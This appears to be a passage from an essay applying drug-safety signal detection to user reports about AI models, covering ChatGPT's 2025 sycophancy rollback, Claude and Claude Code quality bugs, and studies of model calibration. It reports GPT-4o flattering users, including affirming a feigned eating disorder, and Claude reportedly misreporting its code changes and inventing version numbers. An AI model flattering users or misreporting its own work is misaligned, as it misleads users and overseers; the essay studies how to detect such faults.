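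An AI company should expect more masking than a drug regulator. EMA's screening covered 2,799 active substances in 2025, so a surge of reports about one usually has little effect on the rest, but a company may have only a handful of model versions to compare. The company can easily remove reports of an outage, since they arrive together and describe the same thing. Complaints about the assistant's tone would be harder to remove, because some of those users may also mean that it ignored an instruction about tone.

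### How accurate and fast is it?

Regulators judge a screening method by the share of real side effects it flags, the share of its flags that are real, and how soon it flags them. According to the European Medicines Agency's guideline, disproportionality has found many side effects earlier than other methods, but not all kinds. A validation study of the EU database reached a similar conclusion. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* reports that safety monitoring worked best when regulators combined statistical screening with their routine methods.

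Most potential signals don't lead to regulatory action. In 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201, of which 68% came from screening the database and most of the others from the scientific literature. They closed 894 and sent 33 to the EU's drug-safety committee. The committee assessed 60 signals, including these and others from national regulators, and by the end of the year it had recommended changes to the product information for 26. These figures don't measure how many harms the method missed.

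Comparing the number of reports with the number expected misses some signals. The WHO database held 31 reports of sensitivity to light in people taking montelukast, an asthma drug, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. Yet in 2009 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the database, identified a signal by reading the 16 reports it then had. They came from eight countries, and 15 named montelukast as the only suspected drug. Four patients recovered after stopping the drug, and two of them had the reaction again when they restarted it.

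The size of the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation between the two as moderate to weak, even for well-established side effects. A PRR of 4 is therefore a reason to read the 40 reports, but it doesn't mean that the new version ignores four times as many instructions.

### Rofecoxib and the heart attacks

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, came on the market in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it, many of them for arthritis. It increased the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people with arthritis. If 10 in 1,000 such patients normally have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 15, a doctor with 50 of these patients would see one every 16 months instead of one every two years. None of these heart attacks would look unusual, so the doctor would have little reason to suspect the drug,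 let alone report it.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what the WHO database would have shown about rofecoxib and heart attacks. The combination crossed the usual EBGM threshold in the last quarter of 2004, just after the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug. The lower end of the interval later reached 48, compared with a threshold of 2. But 93% of the 2,422 reported heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, and people reported them only after the danger became public.

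The study probably overstates the delay. Its search terms include "Acute myocardial infarction" and "Silent myocardial infarction" but not "Myocardial infarction", the preferred term when someone reports only a "heart attack". The database may have contained an earlier signal under that term.

Two clinical trials provided the decisive evidence. In VIGOR, whose results reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000, 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule out that naproxen protected the heart, which was how many people explained the difference. The drug's label began carrying a warning in April 2002. APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, compared it with a placebo. In September 2004 it showed more heart attacks and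 strokes among patients who had taken rofecoxib for over 18 months. The excess was 16 per 1,000 patients without earlier heart disease. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

Health records could have revealed the problem sooner, because hospitals and doctors record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues also searched databases covering 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as at other times. That figure later fell to about 2 and doesn't account for other differences between users and non-users. Getting access to the records might have taken six months to a year.

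*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British general practice records and counted heart attacks, strokes and heart failure together. The study compared 3,218 patients who had one of these events with similar rofecoxib users who hadn't. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference became statistically significant after the drug had been on the market for three years. The study also compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient. This gave an 83% higher risk, which became significant after two years. Part of that larger figure may come from the drug's growing popularity, since patients were more likely to be taking it in later months even if it had no effect on their risk.

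Both teams knew what they were looking for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick out the combination of rofecoxib and heart attacks from thousands of others, some of which would have looked alarming by chance.

### Wrong answers

Wrong answers from an AI assistant raise the same difficulty, because people already expect them. If they make up 10% of reports about older versions and 12% of reports about the new one, the PRR is only 1.2, regardless of how many people use the new version or how many of them the extra errors mislead.

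With 1,000 reports about the new version and 20,000 about the others, the lower end of the 95% interval would be 1.01. The result would barely pass one of the usual rules and would fail the rule that requires a PRR of at least 2. More reports would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the cause any clearer. The new version might be wrong more often, it might sound more certain and so make users angrier when they discover an error, or its users might check more facts.

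A common complaint also can't produce a high PRR. If a complaint makes up a share *p* of the reports about the older versions, the PRR can't exceed 1/*p*, so the maximum is 10 for a 10% share. If wrong answers made up 60% of those reports, the maximum would be 1.7, and the PRR would stay below 2 even if every report about the new version concerned a wrong answer.

If all versions share a fault to the same degree, the ratio is 1, so a company whose models had always been equally overconfident would find no disproportionality among them. Comparing them with other companies' models might reveal the fault, but only if the companies pooled their reports and sorted them in the same way.

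### Reading the cases

Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is just a number above a threshold, from a full signal, which requires a plausible and new causal link. Staff first check whether the side effect is already in the drug's official information. Then they read the reports, including the free text, to judge whether the drug probably caused the event, a step called causality assessment. According to Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, FDA reviewers establish what the patient took, what happened and in what order, and look for other explanations. They have no fixed formula for combining these findings, so the result still depends mainly on expert judgement.

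The strongest evidence in a single case often comes from stopping the drug and starting it again, as with montelukast. Doctors can seldom do this deliberately if the reaction was dangerous, but an AI company can do something similar as often as it likes. If the student reported the paper from outside her folder, the company could check that she hadn't cancelled her instruction in a later message, and then rerun the conversation with the old and new versions, many times because a model's answers vary. It would also have to reproduce the original harness, which may have removed the instruction.

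Reading reports takes time, and the FDA receives nearly two million a year from drug companies alone, so software does more and more of the preparation. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft from CIOMS working group XIV, whose members come from regulators, universities and industry, describes language models that extract data from reports. It also describes programs that translate reports, find duplicates, help to assess causality and dismiss false signals. EMA assessed more than 200,000 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025 and was also piloting AI to judge cases and review the literature.

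CIOMS recommends more human oversight where an error could do more harm. A person may make each decision with the machine's help, or the machine may decide and a person check the result. Ball and Dal Pan thought in 2022 that programs were not yet good enough to work without review. They report results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of relevant items a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct. In one industry test, programs scored up to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation but 0.36 for finding the sentences that described the side effect. Those programs predate today's language models, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

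A program could code 98% of all reports correctly and still hide an unfamiliar harm by filing every "electric head" under tingling, as happened in the British regulator's published data on paroxetine. Analysts can correct for random errors by collecting more reports, but this doesn't help when the same harm is misfiled every time.

### Counting harms among all users

When the cases look convincing, regulators need to know how common the harm is, which does require a denominator. They can get one through active surveillance, searching for harms as researchers do to measure under-reporting. The US FDA created the Sentinel System in 2008, and by 2016 its database held medical and pharmacy records for 178 million people. Analysts can use such records to find everyone who received a drug, count how many later had a heart attack, and compare them with similar people who took something else. This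 works best for serious events that lead to treatment. It would be little help with the electric-shock sensations of paroxetine withdrawal if patients never mentioned them to a doctor.

Driverless cars are one kind of AI that already has comparable data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the mileage and collisions that companies must report for autonomous cars driven in California, which allow one to calculate collisions per mile. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, contains only cases that someone chose to submit, on average 170 days after the event. Nobody records how much deepfake software is used, so the paper estimates this from the software's popularity on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

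AI companies can search their transcripts for dropped instructions much as Sentinel searches for heart attacks. Wrong answers are harder to count because nobody labels them as wrong the way hospitals record heart attacks, so the companies would have to check a random sample themselves.

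## What did user reports reveal, and miss, when ChatGPT and Claude got worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three episodes in which users complained that an assistant had got worse: ChatGPT in April 2025, Claude in August and September 2025, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026. Each time, users reported faults that the company's tests had missed or underrated. The companies had the best evidence about their own mistakes, but also a reason to present it favorably.

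### Flattery in ChatGPT, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model praised virtually any idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

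*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's timetable for the episode, which lasted about five days. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Results on its standard test questions "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, so their impressions were the only evidence OpenAI had against the update. It released the update because of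 the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

User ratings may also have contributed to the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed.

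Whatever share these ratings had, OpenAI was using the same kind of rating to train the model and to test it. If people press thumbs-up when an assistant flatters them, training on the ratings produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in an A/B test that counts the ratings.

Overconfidence could benefit in the same way. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to a share *a* of confident answers and a smaller share *b* of hedged ones. A share *w* of the answers is wrong, and users notice a share *d* of the errors before they rate. If they never approve of a confident answer that they know to be wrong, the confident version still gets the better rating whenever

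$$a(1 - wd) > b$$

In an invented example, users give a thumbs-up to 12% of confident answers when they notice no error, and to 8% of hedged ones. If 20% of answers are wrong and users notice one error in ten, confident answers get a thumbs-up 11.8% of the time. If users noticed every error, that figure would fall to 9.6%, still above the rate for hedged answers. OpenAI's account shows that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but not that they reward confident wording. Still, the traveller would probably have preferred a plain "1913" to "possibly 1913, but check".

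In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people may tire of. It would help with the traveller's incorrect date only if she discovered the error before anyone asked how satisfied she was.

OpenAI also promised to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress.

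### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had got worse, especially at programming. One wrote that it had "ignored its own plan and messed up the code", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025). Others said it lied about the changes it had made. Some users suspected Anthropic of secretly saving computing power, and others blamed the complainers for letting their conversations or programs grow too long.

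Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
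- From 25 August, some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- Also from 25 August, new code for choosing each next word triggered a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The early reports looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations did not capture what users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not sent as feedback. A thumbs-down was useful even without a comment because it made the conversation easier to inspect.

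Users' experiences also conflicted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one programmer could have trouble all afternoon while a colleague had none. Fewer than 0.0004% of requests through Google's cloud service were sent to the wrong server, so almost everyone who used Claude that way could truthfully say it was working fine.

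Some invented complaint rates show how such a fault can pass for noise. Suppose users complain about one in 1,000 normal answers and one in 100 answers from the wrong servers:

| Answers from the wrong servers | Complaints per million answers | Increase | Wrong servers' share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | | |
| 0.8% | 1,072 | 7% | 7% |
| 16% | 2,440 | 144% | 66% |

In the second row, servers that handled 0.8% of the answers received 7% of the complaints, about nine times their share. This disparity is more informative than a 7% rise in total complaints, which could come from a bad headline or a busy week. An analyst could have seen it without reading any conversations if every report had automatically included the type of server and she had thought to compare servers. Anthropic had no clear way to connect reports with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August,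 its staff didn't immediately link them to the change in traffic that day.

Anthropic still credited user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs, and thanked users for their "detailed community reports" in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). The reports also helped it find where else a known bug had spread. Engineers first saw the word-choice bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. They later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and removed the new code there too.

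Companies have some reason to doubt general complaints. When Anthropic confirmed the first of the faults at the end of August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found it notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that an initial investigation of similar complaints showed no widespread issue (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its evaluations missed real faults in 2025, so a clean result in 2024 is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Anthropic also said in 2024 that it had not changed the model or the systems running it, which is better evidence.

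### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the next episode, which began when the company acted on feedback. In February 2026, Claude Code's default setting let the new Opus 4.6 model reason at length before answering. Users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium effort, having found in its own tests that this made the model only slightly less intelligent. Users soon said that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

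Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. This could easily have been mistaken for satisfaction, though many users may not have known that the setting was affecting their results. Complaints about the frozen screen, an obvious fault, had led the company to make a less obvious fault worse. It restored a higher default on 7 April.

The second change had an effect more like a dropped instruction. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can check why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to clear it once, but a bug made it clear reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users described it as forgetful and repetitive,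 and noticed its odd choice of tools.

The bug deleted Claude's reasoning but not the user's messages. If the student had used Claude Code for her literature review and gone to lunch, her rule about sources would still have been there when she came back, but Claude might have lost its note that a particular paper was outside the folder.

Anthropic believes the same bug caused a separate set of complaints about usage limits. Clearing the reasoning stopped the system from reusing work it had stored from earlier requests, so people reached their limits faster than they expected. A feedback form would probably have put "Claude keeps forgetting things" and "my allowance ran out by noon" into different categories, and different teams might have read them.

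The bug passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and trials by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, so a programmer who started a new session after every break would never have seen it. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

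On 16 April Anthropic made the third change, instructing Claude to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After users complained, staff ran a wider set of tests while removing individual lines from Claude's instructions, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The users' reports prompted the wider tests but didn't identify the cause.

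Anthropic began investigating in early March, but again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. In the explanation it published on 23 April, Anthropic said that people who had used the /feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

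### What a detailed report could show

One exchange on the forum Hacker News shows how useful a specific report can be. A user posted feedback IDs, codes that let Anthropic's staff find the sessions he had reported. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, read all five transcripts. The user had used the high effort setting throughout, so the lower default couldn't explain his trouble. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and had been right on the turns where it reasoned deeply.

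This part of the 2026 episode most resembles the traveller's 1913, because a made-up version number looks just like a real one. Five transcripts can't establish a cause, and when the user tried the setting Cherny suggested, he reported that results were still poor. Anthropic did not include this problem among the three causes it published. Even so, the user and the company each got further with the other's information than they would have alone, because the user could see only that the details were false, while the company could see how much reasoning had preceded each one.

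The best-known complaint, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, was much larger, covering 6,852 saved sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The number of files Claude read for every file it edited fell from 6.6 in early February to two by the middle of March. The share of its edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

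Claude also began to break the project's written rules, for example by using forbidden abbreviations, even though the rules were still in the text it was reading. The analysis gives examples of these lapses but doesn't count them, so the evidence is weakest for instruction-following, which matters most here.

The numbers have other weaknesses. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's logs. The baseline comes from only about 1,200 edits. In March the user was also running many more sessions at once, on more projects. A script for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to those phrases, so it may not have fired earlier only because it didn't exist yet.

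The dates don't fit Anthropic's explanation well either, because most of the fall in reading happened in February, before the first of the three changes. The symptoms do "align closely" with the published causes, as InfoQ finds, but they started too early. Either something else had also gone wrong, or the user's work had changed in a way that required less reading. The analysis was good evidence that this user's sessions had changed, but much weaker evidence of why.

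### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 | Absurd praise |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; everywhere by 18 September | 30 to 44 | Worse answers |
| Claude: wrong characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese in English answers |
| Claude: word choice | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 | Worse answers, now and then |
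| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Less intelligent work |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Slightly worse code |

The two faults that anyone could recognise from a screenshot, the flattery and the foreign characters, were gone in about a week. The others lasted longer, except the length limit, and Anthropic was already investigating when it made that change. Seven faults are too few for a firm rule, and visibility wasn't the only difference between them. The server error affected few people until 29 August, and Anthropic began to fix it six days later. The lower reasoning default was a deliberate change, so the 34 days measure how long the company took to change its mind.

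Different kinds of feedback misled the two companies. OpenAI trusted approval ratings, which the fault had raised. Anthropic had plenty of complaints, but in many of them users said only that Claude had got worse, which some users say even when nothing has changed. A transcript or a reproducible example was more useful to Anthropic than another such complaint.

### Does a fault have to go viral?

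Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI acted on the flattery because it was easy to share on social media. It seemed to affect everyone, and screenshots of it could be funny or alarming. Likes and reposts were a crude way of adding up reports, since they showed that many people had the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to have fed. Those threads led to articles in national magazines but no comparable public response from OpenAI.

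They present this as a conjecture, and the evidence allows other explanations. OpenAI mentions user feedback, early usage and internal signals, without saying how much social media contributed. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the delusions were also harder to fix. They had developed over weeks of conversation, so restoring the previous model couldn't remove them.

The Claude Code episode only partly fits the argument, because it shows that a subtle, uneven fault can attract a large audience. The programming assistant lost its earlier reasoning after an idle hour, a fault that wasn't funny and that many users never encountered. Complaints still spread across Reddit, X and GitHub, and LeadDev calls the AMD analysis "widely circulated". But these users were programmers, many of whom depended on the tool every day. They could see when code failed, and their computers had saved the logs. Someone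 planning a holiday has no such record of how an assistant used to behave.

Publicity was also less effective in 2026. Each post about ChatGPT's flattery showed the fault, and OpenAI could undo the whole update. Posts about Claude Code showed that something was wrong but mixed together the effects of several changes, which engineers needed individual sessions to separate. Seven weeks passed between the first change and Anthropic's explanation. So Dai and colleagues seem right that public outcry is an unreliable way to find faults, though finding them may depend more on users who can document them than on a good joke.

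In all three episodes, users were also comparing the assistant with how it had behaved a few weeks earlier. If a model has been overconfident since its release, users have no better version to remember, and there is no date on which complaints should rise. A fault like that might never lead to a postmortem, so published postmortems can't show how many such faults users have missed.

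## What would it take for user reports to reveal overconfidence?

A user who has never seen a better version has only the answer itself to go on, and experiments suggest that most people judge such answers badly.

### Whether users can tell

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if participants were guessing. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they gave the right answer the higher estimate 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants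 never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their wording didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and people estimated the answers' reliability more accurately when the hedge matched the model's internal probability. These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for them, so the study may exaggerate how much people overestimate the reliability of everyday answers.

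In a larger experiment with plainer errors, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the wrong answers were dangerous, such as one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong answers 3.63.

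Some screenshots also carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated answers with the high-confidence sign 3.77 and those with the low-confidence sign 3.62, a difference about as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

People do notice some errors. In a separate survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. But only 14 of the 1,000 said they always verified what a chatbot told them.

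Repeated use doesn't help much unless people learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five two-choice questions with OpenAI's since-retired GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer.

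When the students learned the right answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the reliable model adopted its final answer, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable model, which had given four wrong answers in a row. When nobody told them the right answers, the shares were 90% and 89%.

A later experiment by the same team ended with a question that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The unreliable model persuaded 48% of the students who received no feedback to abandon their correct answer. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade, so an ordinary assistant would probably do less damage. But like those students, the traveller with the wrong date for the Australian Parliament gets no feedback.

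Showing users the model's uncertainty may not solve this. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. A more structured display led them to click fewer links and search the web less. If people check less, they will find fewer errors to report.

### How well calibrated current models are

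Calibration results vary widely across recent tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored models by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over 200 four-choice questions, so lower is better. Someone who guessed and always said 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. But Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, which suggests that overconfidence isn't inevitable.

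Models seem to be better calibrated when they reason more. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting. In Michael and colleagues' age-at-death task, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for ordinary chat models. A company that lowers its default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in March 2026, could therefore make its product more overconfident as well as less accurate.

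The results are much worse on harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that proved to be clearly stated and still open, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates still helped to rank the problems, since a problem it solved had received a higher estimate than one it didn't solve about 71% of the time.

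Part of the gap comes from the design, because any forecaster who picks the problems it is most confident about will tend to pick ones it has overrated, but that can hardly account for 50 points. The model was also predicting its own future success, which is a different task from judging an answer it has already given.

A model's stated confidence can also be useless as a guide to accuracy on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or associated with lower accuracy. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the stated confidence depended mostly on which model produced it.

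All these tests required the model to give a number, but users mostly get words, and they can argue with the assistant. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) notes that models easily change their position when a user disagrees, and calls calibration over a whole conversation underexplored. A company therefore can't assume that a good test score carries over to its product, and has reason to look for evidence in actual use.

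### Why a confident error proves so little

A calibrated model should be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a single confident error doesn't show that the model is overconfident. Similarly, a heart attack in an older patient taking rofecoxib doesn't by itself show that the drug caused it, because older patients also have heart attacks without the drug.

How an error was found also matters. Suppose a company wants to know whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time or only 70%. It checks one of these answers at random and finds it wrong. This would happen 10% of the time if the accuracy were 90% and 30% of the time if it were 70%, so the result triples the odds that the accuracy is 70% rather than 90%. Now suppose a user reports a wrong answer instead. With millions of answers a day, the company would almost certainly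 receive at least one such report at either accuracy, so receiving one is almost no evidence of which is correct.

Users don't report a fixed share of errors. If they did, the number of reports might be more informative. In an invented example, two models each give 10,000 answers at 90% confidence. Users flag 5% of the first model's wrong answers and approve 0.5% of its right ones. The second model is right only 70% of the time, but its persuasive tone cuts the flagging rate to a third of the first model's.

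| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Complaints | 50 | 50 |
| Approvals | 45 | 35 |
| Approvals as a share of feedback | 47% | 41% |

Anyone who read the last row as accuracy would think both models were terrible, and almost equally bad. The difference of ten approvals could easily be chance. If the persuasive tone also raised the approval rate from 0.5% to 0.64%, the second model would get 45 approvals too, and the feedback on the two models would be identical.

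In general, if a model gives *N* answers and a share *a* of them is right, users flag a share *f* of the wrong ones and approve a share *g* of the right ones, then

$$\text{complaints} = N(1-a)f, \qquad \text{approvals} = N a g$$

The company knows *N* and the two counts, which give it two equations for three unknowns, *a*, *f* and *g*. More feedback makes the counts more precise but doesn't add a third equation.

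Flagging might not drop as low as a third. In the final round of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model always argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of students in conversation, but only 17% when it gave the same answer in a one-line hint. Conversation therefore cut the share who rejected the error from 83% to 58%, or by about 30%. A confident tone could also make users more likely to complain. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, people who had seen a high-confidence sign lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low-confidence one. Users of an overconfident assistant may discover fewer errors but be angrier, and both effects would have to be measured to know which matters more for complaints.

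User ratings can differ greatly from the actual quality of answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment in which ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. Morandi and Viswanathan tried to make such corrections with statistics alone. They took 10,232 model answers already graded by GPT-4, treated the grades as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers. In the main test, 62.5% of the answers were good, but the simulated ratings suggested 26.2%. The best method estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

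Even that result required an assumption about how much more often users respond to a bad answer than to a good one. Morandi and Viswanathan think a company can estimate this from its own feedback, but the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up also depends on how many answers were bad, which is what the company is trying to find out. In the example above, the calibrated model gets 1.1 complaints per approval, although its users are ten times as likely to respond to a wrong answer as to a right one.

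The simulated users also never approved a bad answer. Real users do, and overconfidence gives them more reason to.

Reading users' messages gives more data than collecting ratings, but it can also miss errors that users don't notice. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers using an internal AI assistant. The programmers rated only 0.6% of turns, while a language model found praise or annoyance in about 8%. The researchers point out that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

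Users also tend to praise a model for not refusing unsuitable requests, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). If they also prefer getting an answer to being told "I don't know", ratings will favour models that guess. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it couldn't look anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Users who couldn't recognise the extra wrong answers might well prefer it.

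### What a useful report would contain

A report would be more useful for judging calibration if it recorded how confident the answer sounded, how the user understood it, how and when the user found the error, and what the correct answer was. The company would also need to know how many other answers had sounded equally confident.

Software can record how confident an answer sounded. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that scores a text's assertiveness from 0 to 1. For short texts, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers collected people's judgements of how much confidence various hedges convey. A company could use such data to estimate how much confidence "I think" conveys to its readers, though readers will still differ. It would need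 to score each claim separately, because a long answer may express justified confidence in only some of its claims.

Only the user knows how she understood the answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. If a user reports a wrong answer that said "probably", the company needs to know how she read it. If she took it as a guess, it would be an ordinary error, but if she took it as a fact, the answer might need clearer wording even if the model was well calibrated.

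The date of discovery matters because users find errors slowly. Suppose two versions of a model have each made 1,000 errors, and users flag 2% of errors within a week and 5% within three months. A version that has been out for a week will have 20 complaints, while one that has been out for three months will have 50. The newer version looks much better only because users have had less time to find its errors. The company should compare complaints over the same length of time after each version's release. It should also ask how the user found the error, since users are more likely to report an error that the first search result exposes than one that takes hours of research to find.

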